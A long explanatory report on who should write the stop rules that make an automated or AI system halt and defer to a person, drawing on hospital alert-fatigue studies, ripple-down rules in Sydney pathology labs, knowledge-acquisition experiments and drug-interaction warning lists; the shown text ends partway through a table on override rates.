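# Who should write the rules that make an AI system stop and defer

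## Stop rules, their authors and the two ways they fail

A stop rule, or escalation trigger, is a condition that makes an automated system halt, warn someone, or pass a case to a person. Any system that works on its own needs such rules because it will eventually meet a case it should not settle alone. Domain experts can write them. These are people trained in the field where the system works, such as physicians or pharmacists, who may never have programmed. Engineers, meaning anyone who builds or configures the system, including a vendor's staff, can also write them. The two groups can share the work, or a program can learn the rules from past cases. Hardly any study has compared these approaches on the same task. The existing evidence consists of several decades of measurements on individual rules, mostly from hospitals, and a much smaller record from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

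For a concrete rule, take a patient who asks an AI system to renew a prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner. The system runs through some screening questions, and the patient reports unusual bruising. Blood thinners prevent clots at the price of easier bleeding, so new bruises can be an early sign of something dangerous. The system must now stop and hand the request to a physician. (The trigger comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), on a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions.)

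### Five jobs inside one rule

Writing that rule sounds like a single task, but it breaks down into five, and they call for different people.

Somebody has to name the hazard, and that takes medical knowledge, which skill with software can't replace. For this drug, they have to know that bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, a new course of aspirin and an upcoming operation all matter.

Because people on blood thinners bruise easily, somebody then has to decide how much bruising should trigger the rule. Utah's version sets a very low threshold, where a single "yes" to any screening question sends the request to a physician. A higher threshold might require two signs at once. The choice depends on how bad a missed bleed is compared with a wasted physician review, which is a judgement about patients and clinics. An engineer can work out how often the rule would fire at each setting, which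 helps a lot but doesn't settle which setting is right.

The rule also has to be connected to patient data. This is easy if the patient ticks a box marked "unusual bruising", but if she types that her arms look like she lost a fight, the software has to recognise that as unusual bruising. Some rules that a physician would want cannot run at all because the system lacks the data they need. The Utah office points out that a pharmacy dispensing record shows which prescriptions a patient filled but does not reliably include kidney tests, blood pressure trends or hospital discharge notes.

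Drug-allergy warnings have the same problem, even though the medical rule behind them is very simple. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, reviewed 69 articles on them. In one hospital's notes, staff had only partly filled in 114 of 117 drug-allergy boxes and left the other three empty. In another study, 55 patients with a negative penicillin skin test came back within the year, and staff put the allergy back on 20 of their records without a proper reason. Even a sound rule will misfire on records like these. Connecting rules to data is mostly a job for people who know the system, but an engineer who has never watched anyone fill in an allergy box will probably overestimate the quality of the data in it.

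Testing means running the rule on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. An engineer can build the test, but a clinician is needed to judge whether stopping was justified in a given case.

The last job is revising the rules, which takes both physicians, who hear when the medical advice on a drug changes, and engineers, who hear when an update renames a data field. They also need permission to make changes. According to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, the people who run a health system's software often have little or no control over the logic of the drug-interaction rules they buy.

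The question "who wrote this rule?" can therefore have five different answers. A hospital might say that its clinicians wrote a trigger when they only named the hazard and the threshold is the vendor's default.

### Counting the failures

A stop rule can fail by letting a dangerous case through, which is a missed hazard, or by firing where nobody needed to look, which is a false alarm. Missed hazards come in two kinds that are worth keeping apart: either no trigger fired, or a trigger fired and the person on the receiving end ignored it. Four measures cover most of this:

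- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases in which the trigger fires.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases in which the trigger stays silent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of firings that had real danger behind them.
- Override rate is the share of alerts that the recipient dismisses without doing what they advise.

In this invented example, a system handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. Trigger A has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, while Trigger B has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Staff who get Trigger A's alerts have learned that most are false alarms, so they heed only 10% of them. Staff who get Trigger B's alerts heed 60%.

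| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 45% |
| Share of alerts that staff heed (assumed) | 10% | 60% |
| Hazards caught | 9 | 48 |
| Missed because no trigger fired | 10 | 20 |
| Missed because staff ignored the alert | 81 | 32 |

On paper Trigger A is the better detector of danger. In use it catches 9 hazards against 48 for Trigger B. The protection that a rule gives is a product:

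share of hazards caught = sensitivity × chance that someone heeds the alert

This is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, for Trigger A and 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, for Trigger B. Staff would have to heed 53% of Trigger A's alerts to catch as many hazards as they do with Trigger B. They act on about the same number of alerts from each, 108 from Trigger A and 107 from Trigger B, but catch five times as many hazards with Trigger B.

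A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that staff are negligent. Staff override 90% of Trigger A's alerts, but 891 of the 972 alerts they dismiss are false, so a reviewer who went back over the cases would class more than nine in ten of the dismissals as appropriate. The other 81 are dangerous cases that staff miss. The same caution applies to the override rates that hospitals report, which range from 49% to 96% in published figures.

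Trigger A's poor positive predictive value is to be expected when danger is rare. Even a good detector then produces mostly false alarms, because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that this holds even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were dangerous, Trigger A would give 9 true alarms and 999 false ones, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before.

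### What a threshold costs, and who pays

Many triggers fire when a score passes a threshold, and somebody has to choose that threshold. Medicine has a standard method for this, which *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. They asked how likely a disease must be before treatment makes sense. The malaria paper extends the question to other decisions, including when to refer a patient to a higher level of care, which is roughly what a stop rule does.

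Say the probability of danger in a case is p. If the trigger stays silent, the expected cost is p × C(miss). If it fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Firing is the cheaper option whenever

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a missed bleed is 99 times as bad as a wasted physician review, the system should hand over every case with more than a 1% chance of a bleed.

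Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, worked this through for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancer. They measured harm as the percentage of patients who die or are severely harmed, and put it at 95 for a missed cancer and 5 for needless surgery. Harm is still 15 when doctors catch the cancer, because some of those patients do badly anyway, so missing it adds 80. The risk threshold is then 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

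At that setting the model flags 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours. Moving the same model's threshold to 31%, which gives the fewest total errors, changes those figures to 88% and 85%. Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors assumes that a missed cancer and a needless operation are equally bad. An engineer who lets the software find the "optimal" threshold has therefore made a medical decision, possibly without noticing. Wynants and colleagues think the right threshold depends on the clinical setting, and that nobody can determine it from the data alone. When waiting lists are long, false alarms do more harm because they delay care for people who need it.

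The formula can also be used in reverse to audit someone else's rule, since every threshold implies how much worse a miss is than a needless referral, whether or not the person who set it wrote that down. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds between 5% and 30% for sending a cell sample to an expert. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, while a 30% threshold implies that it is about 2.3 times as bad.

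This assumes that the author cares about both misses and false alarms. An author who is held responsible only for misses has a C(false alarm) of zero, so the threshold drops to zero and the trigger fires on everything. An author who is held responsible only for physicians' time will raise the threshold until the trigger almost never fires.

Something like the first situation seems to have arisen with clinical decision support, the hospital software that warns or advises clinicians. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, argued that vendors may resist cutting back on warnings because they fear lawsuits, and that excessive warnings may raise the malpractice risk of physicians who ignore them. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, wrote that the vendor market had still not produced a solution to over-inclusive drug-interaction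 warnings. A panel of eminent specialists has the same lopsided incentives as engineers if its members list every interaction they would worry about and never have to click through the resulting alerts.

The formula also handles each case separately and assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. If people heed alarms less as false ones pile up, then each false alarm not only wastes minutes but also makes the next true alarm a little less likely to get a response. How much this adds to the harm depends on how people behave.

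### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In the laboratory, people tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none. If staff in the invented example matched their response rate in the same way, Trigger A would catch 7 or 8 hazards and Trigger B about 36. The assumed figures are therefore a bit high for both triggers, but the ranking stays the same.

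Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm reliability in a simulated chemical plant. When only 10% of alarms were true, participants ended up answering about 16% of them on average. When 70% or more were true, they answered nearly all. Individuals differed considerably, however. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, while others answered some and a few answered every one.

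Ignoring the alarms was the sensible way to earn money in this experiment. The payoffs treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and under the cost rule that means acting only when the chance of danger is above 50%. With real hazards the two errors are rarely equally bad, so what people do for a few euros may not carry over to a hospital ward.

Manzey and colleagues got a more useful result when they let people check an alarm against the underlying data before responding, which took about eight seconds. People almost stopped ignoring alarms and checked nearly all of them, even when nine in ten were false. Raising the checking time to about 14 seconds in a third experiment made little difference, although a heavier workload in a fourth did have an effect. Checking slowed participants' other task. Where half or more of the alarms were false, they completed about 61 orders, against 75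 in the experiment without checks. Still, this suggests a remedy that doesn't involve thresholds. A handover that arrives with the patient's answers and drug history should be less likely to be ignored than one that only flashes a warning.

The pattern looks similar on real wards, though the data are noisier. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms for intensive care patients and 1.0% of those on the general ward required action. Ward nurses who had heard fewer than 30 needless alarms from a patient in the previous two hours took about 7.7 minutes to respond to the next potentially critical one, compared with 15.6 minutes after 80 or more. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, so some of the delay may reflect busier nurses.

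*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a later video study, again found that under 1% of alarms required action, with a mean response time of over ten minutes. But nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The single heeding rate in the invented example is therefore a simplification, because people can pick out the alarms that matter when an alarm carries information about what is wrong.

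The largest numbers come from computer logs. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder dropped by 30%. Repeating the same reminder for the same patient also lowered acceptance. Newly launched reminders did not lose their effect over time, and the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. This suggests that the problem is the volume and repetition of reminders, more than clinicians gradually getting used to an alert. These are correlations between clinicians, so they can't prove that cutting reminders would raise acceptance by the same amount.

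Newer work has also found problems with alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Some staff had switched the alarms off on purpose. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, also from 2026, one participant said the hospital's alerts caused them no fatigue because they were too poor for anyone to rely on.

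Aviation provides a good counterexample. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned controllers of a possible mid-air conflict. Although 45% were false, they found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts, or that they responded more slowly in centres with more false ones. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. They could see the traffic for themselves, which put them in much the same position as Manzey and colleagues' participants once those participants could check.

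Cutting false alarms usually means more misses, and people also react to those. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots fly a tracking task while watching for traffic conflicts. With four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied less than with equal numbers of each, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are justified. Trigger B's advantage therefore doesn't show that a specific trigger is always better than a sensitive one. That depends on how much less people heed a trigger that gives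 more false alarms, and on what happens when the trigger stays silent.

### Where the hospital comparison breaks down

Most of the evidence on stop rules comes from hospital computing, because the software logs each time a rule fires and what the clinician did next, and the patient's record often shows the outcome. Rules there also come from both kinds of author. Légat and colleagues found that some organisations wrote their own and others used a vendor's. Nothing comparable exists yet for AI systems that act on their own.

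But a hospital alert interrupts a human who is already making the decision. If the alert fails to fire, a physician still has the prescription on the screen and may spot the problem unaided. With an AI stop rule, the trigger determines whether a human sees the case at all. If the bruising question fails to fire, the renewal goes through without human review. A miss therefore does more harm than it would in a hospital, so the cost rule calls for a lower threshold.

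The ranking in the invented example can even reverse. If the system makes a hard stop, so that nothing happens until a physician has dealt with the case, and physicians read every handover properly, Trigger A catches 90 hazards and Trigger B only 80. However, Trigger A requires 1,080 physician reviews, compared with 179 for Trigger B.

It is unclear whether physicians would read 1,080 handovers properly. The Utah office says that in ordinary prescription renewal, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests, approving them with limited individual review. A doctor who approves by reflex has overridden the alert as much as one who clicks it away. A hard stop guarantees that the case reaches a person, who may still not pay attention to it.

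The same AI system can also move from one side of this divide to the other. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so a human checks it even if the trigger doesn't fire, much as in a hospital. Once that review ends, a physician is brought in only if the trigger fires. The trigger's wording is the same and its sensitivity may be too, but there is no longer anyone to catch the patients it misses.

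## Laboratory rules written by pathologists in Sydney

In the early 1990s, St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney began using PEIRS (Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System), a program that added comments to laboratory reports to help doctors understand the results. A staff pathologist maintained all its rules during normal working hours and needed no programming skills. The system gained more than 950 rules in nine months, or about 24 a week.

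A rule that adds a comment to a blood test doesn't stop anything, but it has the same two parts as a stop rule, a condition on the patient's data and an action to take when the condition holds. PEIRS is also one of the clearest cases of a domain expert writing such rules without an engineer in between, which people had found very hard to arrange.

### The knowledge-engineering bottleneck

In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules that its builders had developed with physicians. Such programs became known as expert systems, and they created the job of knowledge engineer. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the knowledge engineer as someone who applies the tools of AI research to problems that need an expert's knowledge. In practice, the engineer interviewed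 the expert and turned the answers into rules.

Getting the knowledge out of the expert was the slow part. *Learning Linear Causal Models* uses the term "knowledge bottleneck" for the difficulties engineers ran into, citing Feigenbaum's paper. One difficulty is that experts know more than they can list. A pathologist who looks at a strange thyroid report can often say what is odd about it within a minute. Asked to list everything that can make a thyroid report strange, the same pathologist will leave things out, because much of this knowledge only comes to mind when a case requires it.

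The interview also needs both a domain expert and a knowledge engineer. As Thoméré, Barker and colleagues (2002) explain in *A Web-based Ontology Browsing and Editing System*, domain experts don't have the skills to build a large store of knowledge, and knowledge engineers don't have the expertise to replace them. The engineer can't tell whether a rule is medically silly, and the expert can't check it by reading the code.

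Rules can also interfere with each other. For example, a system might have a rule that comments on an overactive thyroid. If it gives the wrong comment for a patient on thyroid tablets, someone might add a rule that gives every patient on tablets a comment about the dose. This fixes the comment for the original patient, but now patients on tablets whose results are normal get a comment about the dose too. An engineer can catch this by hand in a system of 20 rules, but in a system of several hundred, every repair means testing all the other rules again.

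Laboratories were still struggling with this in 2000, according to *Promise versus practice of expert systems* (Skjei, 2000), an article in a pathology trade magazine. Bruce Friedman, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, said vendors had generally sold toolkits instead of finished rules, which reduced their legal exposure. Many laboratories paid for the toolkit and never got any rules running. Fear of lawsuits seems to have left these laboratories with software that had no rules, whereas in hospitals it may have led to too many drug-interaction warnings.

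### Ripple-down rules

The designers of PEIRS avoided the interview altogether. Their method, ripple-down rules, never requires the expert to state a general truth about medicine. The program runs on real reports from the beginning, even when it has hardly any rules, and the expert corrects it:

1. The pathologist notices a wrong comment on a real patient's report, or a missing one, and enters the right comment.
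2. The program finds the rule that fired and brings up its stored case, which is the earlier patient for whom somebody wrote that rule. It lists the features on which the two patients differ.
3. The pathologist picks the difference that justifies the new comment.
4. The program attaches the new rule as an exception to the rule that fired, and to no other rule.
5. The program checks that earlier stored cases keep their comments. If one would change, the pathologist has to pick a further difference.

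An invented thyroid example relies on the relationship between two hormones. The thyroid gland makes thyroxine, and the pituitary gland makes TSH, which stimulates the thyroid. When the blood contains too much thyroxine, TSH normally falls.

Anna is 45, with low TSH and high thyroxine. The program has no rules yet, so her report has no comment, and the pathologist writes Rule 1. The next patient, Ben, is 62 and has similar results, so the program applies Rule 1 and suggests an overactive thyroid. This is wrong, because Ben takes thyroxine tablets. The program shows that he differs from Anna in age, sex and tablet use, and the pathologist picks tablet use as the condition for Rule 2.

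Carol also takes the tablets, so Rule 2 fires and suggests that her dose is too high. But Carol has had thyroid cancer, after which doctors often keep TSH low on purpose, because TSH can stimulate any remaining cancer cells. The pathologist picks the cancer as the difference between Carol and Ben.

| Rule | Prompted by | Condition | Comment | When the program tries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | TSH is low | Suggests an overactive thyroid | On every report |
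| 2 | Ben | Takes thyroxine tablets | Dose may be too high | Only if Rule 1 holds |
| 3 | Carol | Has had thyroid cancer | Low TSH may be intended; compare with target | Only if Rule 2 holds |

A new report starts at Rule 1 and moves down through the exceptions for as long as their conditions hold. The last rule whose conditions hold supplies the comment. A report for someone on tablets with normal TSH never reaches Rule 2, which prevents many needless dose comments. Anna's report never reaches Rule 3, so that rule can't affect her. The pathologist who adds rule 951 only has to explain why one patient is different from another, without remembering the other 950 rules.

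This is a clever way round the bottleneck, but the software checks only that a new rule agrees with the stored cases. Ensuring that the rule is sensible still takes someone who knows medicine. Suppose the pathologist had based Rule 2 on Ben's age, with the condition "over 60". The program would have accepted it, because Anna would keep her comment and Ben would get the right one. From then on, every 70-year-old with an overactive thyroid would get a comment about the dose of tablets they don't take.

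Like any other rule, the method also depends on patchy data. If nobody writes on the request form that Ben takes tablets, he gets the same comment as Anna.

PEIRS covered thyroid tests, arterial blood gases and several other groups of tests. Its developers reported one limitation on extending it to other common tests. When a report needed several comments, the pathologist had to add rules more than once.

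### From a hospital to a product

Glenn Edwards, a pathologist who had worked on PEIRS, later became chief executive of Pacific Knowledge Systems, a Sydney company that sold a successor to PEIRS called Lab Wizard. He told Skjei about a test site in Perth that handled more than 3,500 samples a day. Over about 18 months, a handful of pathologists and laboratory scientists there had built rules for 34 panels of tests, including diabetes, fertility and anaemia. Edwards said they needed nothing from the IT department except backups and routine maintenance.

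The method's developers later published figures from a commercial laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while the system interpreted six million cases. That comes to about 550 new rules a month, or one for every 375 cases. People evidently found rules easy to add, since they kept up this rate for more than two years. The rules were also never finished, so a hospital that pays a vendor for a completed set, and has no one to correct it afterwards, is buying something quite different.

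Six million cases in 29 months is almost 7,000 a day, far too many for pathologists to read, so somebody has to decide which reports they see. Edwards explained that the laboratory in Perth set its own criteria for this. Reports that met the criteria went straight to the doctor, and specialists reviewed a smaller group of unusual or complicated ones. This is a stop rule, in addition to all the rules about comments. It matters more than any one of them because pathologists can only correct the reports that reach them.

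The evidence for ripple-down rules comes mostly from people who invented the method or had a company to sell it. This doesn't make the numbers false, and a count of rules is hard to get badly wrong. But a large number of rules shows only that experts can write them quickly, not that the comments are right. Edwards also said that general practitioners "relish" the comments, but as chief executive he had an interest in saying so. Outside reviewers would have to check a sample of all reports, including those that no pathologist had read, to estimate how many hazards the rules missed or how many needless comments they produced.

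### Experts against knowledge engineers

PEIRS can't show whether pathologists or knowledge engineers write better rules, because nobody asked a knowledge engineer to write the same thyroid rules as the pathologist in Sydney. *Experimental Evaluation of KA Techniques and Methods*, by Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, gives one reason such comparisons are difficult. Knowledge acquisition methods are meant to get good knowledge out of an expert, so anyone evaluating one has to test the knowledge as well as run the experiment.

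The most direct attempts came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. In these attempts, which didn't test stop rules, participants entered textbook science or military know-how into a computer, which then had to answer questions or analyse a situation.

DARPA's Rapid Knowledge Formation programme ran from 1999 to 2003. According to UT Austin's *Rapid Knowledge Formation*, it aimed to let people with no training in AI build these stores of knowledge efficiently and accurately. In the summer of 2001, an outside evaluator hired four biologists, three graduate students and one undergraduate, to try a tool named SHAKEN. The biologists drew diagrams of concepts and the links between them, and the software translated the diagrams into logic. After four days of training, each biologist spent four weeks entering part of a cell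 biology textbook. Two knowledge engineers did the same job. Another biologist then graded each version's answers to standard test questions on a scale from 0 to 3.

Thoméré and colleagues reported an average score for each author:

| Authors | Scores out of 3, best first |
|---|---|
| The four biologists | 2.48, 2.12, 2.02, 1.66 |
| The two knowledge engineers | 2.44, 2.26 |

The engineers scored higher on average, 2.35 to 2.07, although the best biologist beat them. Both engineers had helped design and build SHAKEN and knew some biology, so they were not typical of engineers working in an unfamiliar field.

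Thoméré and colleagues describe the difference as small but statistically significant, which can only be true if every graded answer counts as a separate observation. If the sample is the six rule writers, a gap of 0.28 could easily be chance, because the biologists differed from each other by as much as 0.82. Going by this experiment, a project's choice of biologist matters more than whether it hires a biologist or an engineer.

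Writing a rule is harder than describing how a virus enters a cell, though. Cycorp, a Texas company, built a rival tool for the same programme. Matthews (2004) admits in *KRAKEN*, the company's final report, that in the first year four experts together wrote only three rules over several weeks, and that the rules were mediocre. In the second year, two military experts wrote ten rules in five days while also describing two battle plans. Matthews partly credits a clearer task, since the experts knew which questions their rules had to answer.

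Russ (2003), in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF*, put the number of rules each expert wrote in the second year at five to seven, and still saw this as a sign of how much trouble experts had with rules. He proposed that software should learn the rules from examples, because describing an example is easier than writing a rule. PEIRS relied on much the same insight, except that the pathologist still chose which feature of the example mattered.

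By the third year, Cycorp had replaced rule writing with something like a flowchart editor. Three military veterans used it to describe how they judge terrain, entering 40 to 52 facts an hour. Cycorp's specialists, using a mixture of tools, entered 13 to 37. Matthews concedes that the specialists' entries may have been more complex, so the difference doesn't prove that veterans are faster at the same work. Cycorp staff also had to connect the pieces that different veterans had drawn.

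Vulcan's Project Halo began with engineers alone. Three teams of AI specialists encoded 70 pages of a chemistry course, and their systems answered between 30% and 50% of the related questions from an American exam for advanced school pupils. The encoding cost $10,000 a page, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*. Vulcan then paid for a tool, AURA, that would let scientists do the encoding themselves.

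*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes an outside firm's test of AURA in biology, chemistry and physics. Nine students, most of them graduates, had 20 hours of training and then about 120 hours to enter their material. They were compared with three scientists who had worked alongside AURA's developers for months. Both groups were domain experts, so the experiment measured the effect of practice with the tool. The only comparison with engineers is with the AI specialists in the earlier chemistry project. Gunning and colleagues report that newly trained students scored 40% to 50%, similar to those specialists, but the students had a newer tool and their test used questions chosen to suit its abilities.

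A small follow-up in biology is more informative. One of the better students had scored 21% after 120 hours. After another 180 hours, she reached 60%, the same score the experienced biologist got when limited to 120 hours. This compares only one student with one expert, but it suggests that the students struggled with the software rather than the biology. If so, some of that difficulty may go away now that experts can write rules for a language model in plain English.

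Three biologists in India, working as a team, built the version that did best on unfamiliar biology questions. It answered 75% of them, compared with 47% for the experienced biologist working alone. Two knowledge engineers had trained the team. Gunning and colleagues give only a qualified "yes" to whether the team did better, because the working conditions were so different.

All of these experts relied on engineers. Engineers had built AURA's library of basic concepts and fixed the list of relations that could connect them. A scientist who needed a new relation, such as "blocks" or "is a side effect of", had to ask an engineer for it. In OPAL, an earlier Stanford system, engineers similarly designed on-screen forms that cancer specialists filled in with the details of chemotherapy plans. In PEIRS, too, somebody had to program the method before the pathologist could add any rules.

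Schrag, Pool and colleagues (2022) compared experts and knowledge engineers in a large experiment. In *Experimental Evaluation of Subject Matter Expert-Oriented Knowledge Base Authoring Tools*, they concluded that mixed teams may be best for large projects and that experts shouldn't have to work alone.

At a headache clinic in Beijing, headache specialists and knowledge engineers wrote a system's rules together. *Validation of a guideline-based decision support system* (Dong, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes how they started from an international classification that lists the criteria for each type of headache but not the order in which a doctor should consider them. The specialists drew that order as flowcharts, which both groups could read, and the engineers turned the flowcharts into rules. Among 543 patients, the system recognised 159 of 160 cases of ordinary migraine without aura,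 but only 37 of 59 cases of "probable" migraine, in which patients only partly fitted the criteria. The specialists drew on clinical experience in these cases, and the rules apparently didn't contain enough of it.

The Beijing team also included red flags, such as a sudden onset or the worst headache of the patient's life, to rule out strokes, tumours and infections before the system tried to identify the type of headache. These are much closer to stop rules than anything in the American experiments, but the accuracy figures cover only the headache types.

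### Errors that nobody notices

The cases so far are decent evidence that domain experts can write rules themselves, given a suitable tool and some practice. It is less certain whether they can write good stop rules by correcting mistakes, as the pathologist in Sydney did, because someone has to notice a mistake before correcting it.

Diana, a fourth invented patient, has a failing pituitary gland. Her TSH is low, so her thyroid makes too little thyroxine. Rule 1 fires and suggests an overactive thyroid, when hers is underactive. A pathologist who reads the report will spot that the thyroxine is low as well and add an exception, so that the next patient like Diana gets the right comment.

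But a failing pituitary can also leave TSH in the normal range. In that case no rule fires, so the report has no wrong comment for anyone to notice. The report may also lack the result that matters, the patient's thyroxine. Gilbert Hakim, chief executive of a laboratory software company, told Skjei about rules that save money by ordering TSH first and further thyroid tests only if TSH is abnormal. Under such a rule, the laboratory would not measure thyroxine in a patient whose TSH is normal.

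Rare hazards are hard to catch even when the evidence is in the reports. Suppose a dangerous pattern appears once in 100,000 reports at a laboratory that handles 3,500 a day, or about once a month. If pathologists read a random 5% of reports, they will find it about once every 19 months, missing an average of 19 patients for each one they find. Somebody has to think of a hazard like this in advance, which is what the old interviews were for. They were slow, but they gave experts a reason to discuss patients who hadn't turned up yet.

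Project Halo shows how badly rules can do outside the cases that shaped them. The experienced chemist's version answered 73% of the practice questions, which the chemist could consult while working, and 18% of all the new ones. Gunning and colleagues blame this partly on too much tuning to the practice questions and partly on missing features in AURA. Ripple-down rules have the advantage that their practice cases are real patients, so they at least cover the common problems.

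To deal with some of the unknowns, Matthews suggests that the expert decide beforehand whether the system should assume the worst, assume that all is well, or stop the analysis when a piece of information is missing. An expert who can't list every hazard can still say that no one should renew a certain drug without a recent kidney test.

Changes in the surrounding system can also cause errors that nobody sees. Friedman gave Skjei the example of a physician who sets up a rule to show only certain test results, then changes schedule and forgets the rule. Important results may stop arriving without the physician knowing. Ripple-down rules make it easy to fix a rule that gives a bad comment, but there is no comment to fix when a rule stops firing because a data code has changed, as happened at a Boston hospital.

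Mistakes also matter less when commenting on reports. A needless comment takes a doctor a few seconds to read, whereas a needless stop delays a patient's treatment and takes up a physician's time. The figures from Sydney and Perth don't show how well the method would work where mistakes are more serious.

An AI system that renews prescriptions might well drift in a dangerous direction if it used ripple-down rules to decide when to stop. Every false alarm would go to a physician, who could write an exception on the spot. Missed hazards would go straight to the pharmacy, and no one would write a rule for them unless a patient came to harm and somebody traced it to the renewal. Physicians would mostly be teaching the system to stop less often, and some of their exceptions, like the one based on Ben's age, would be so broad that they let dangerous cases through as well. To correct for this, physicians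 would also have to read a regular random sample of the renewals that the system had let through, and the sample would need to be large if the hazards are rare.

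## Drug-interaction warnings: commercial lists and clinician panels

The pathologist in Sydney added rules as mistakes turned up, so a hazard that nobody noticed never got a rule. Drug-interaction software instead starts with a list of thousands of pairs of drugs that may harm a patient who takes both. The list should miss few known interactions, but doctors dismiss most of the warnings it produces.

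### From the vendor's editors to the doctor's screen

A hospital can compile its own list of drug interactions, but many buy one from a vendor such as First DataBank, Wolters Kluwer or Cerner Multum (U.S. Pharmacist, 2013). The vendor's editors review the research and manufacturers' product labels, choose which drug pairs to include, and grade them by severity. The hospital connects the list to its prescribing software and chooses what to display. Not every hospital can spare the clinical staff to edit individual entries, so hospitals often keep the vendor's choices. Some display every interaction with the same prominence, whether it is minor or potentially fatal.

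The vendor's staff therefore identify the hazard and, by grading it, largely set the threshold. They may know a lot about pharmacology, but they don't see the patients or receive the warnings.

Commercial vendors also work from poor evidence. For *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (2013), Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues spoke to the three leading vendors, who said that little research exists on how likely a given interaction is to hurt anyone. The vendors therefore rely on package inserts, which they considered inaccurate and out of date. The inserts also tend to list too many interactions. Phansalkar and colleagues cite an analysis by Seidling and colleagues in which following published research instead of the inserts could have cut alerts for statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, by 55%.

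Missing data cause further needless warnings. The antifungal drug itraconazole interacts with some stomach-acid drugs when the patient takes it as a capsule, but not as a solution. A rule based only on the drug's name will warn about both. Vendors know that kidney function matters for many interactions, but their rules can use it only if the hospital's record system supplies the laboratory result. Hospitals also disagree on what counts as kidney failure. Some vendors told Phansalkar and colleagues they were frustrated that hospitals and the makers of record systems gave them so little help with this.

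Samsung Medical Center in Seoul built its own record system but takes its rules from Wolters Kluwer. The rules are updated monthly and don't use laboratory data. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) counted 102,887 warnings in the hospital's emergency department over 18 months, or about 14 per 100 orders. Doctors overrode 64% of them, which is low for this field. American Medical News (2009) reported that physicians ignore over 90% of drug-safety alerts and that the severity grade made little difference. Samsung's rate may be lower because its warnings appear as a line of text under the order instead of a box that the doctor has to close.

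### Reading an override rate

It is tempting to treat a 90% override rate as proof that the rules are bad. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. When reviewers went back over the patients' records, they judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The spread makes more sense by type of alert:

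| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug–drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

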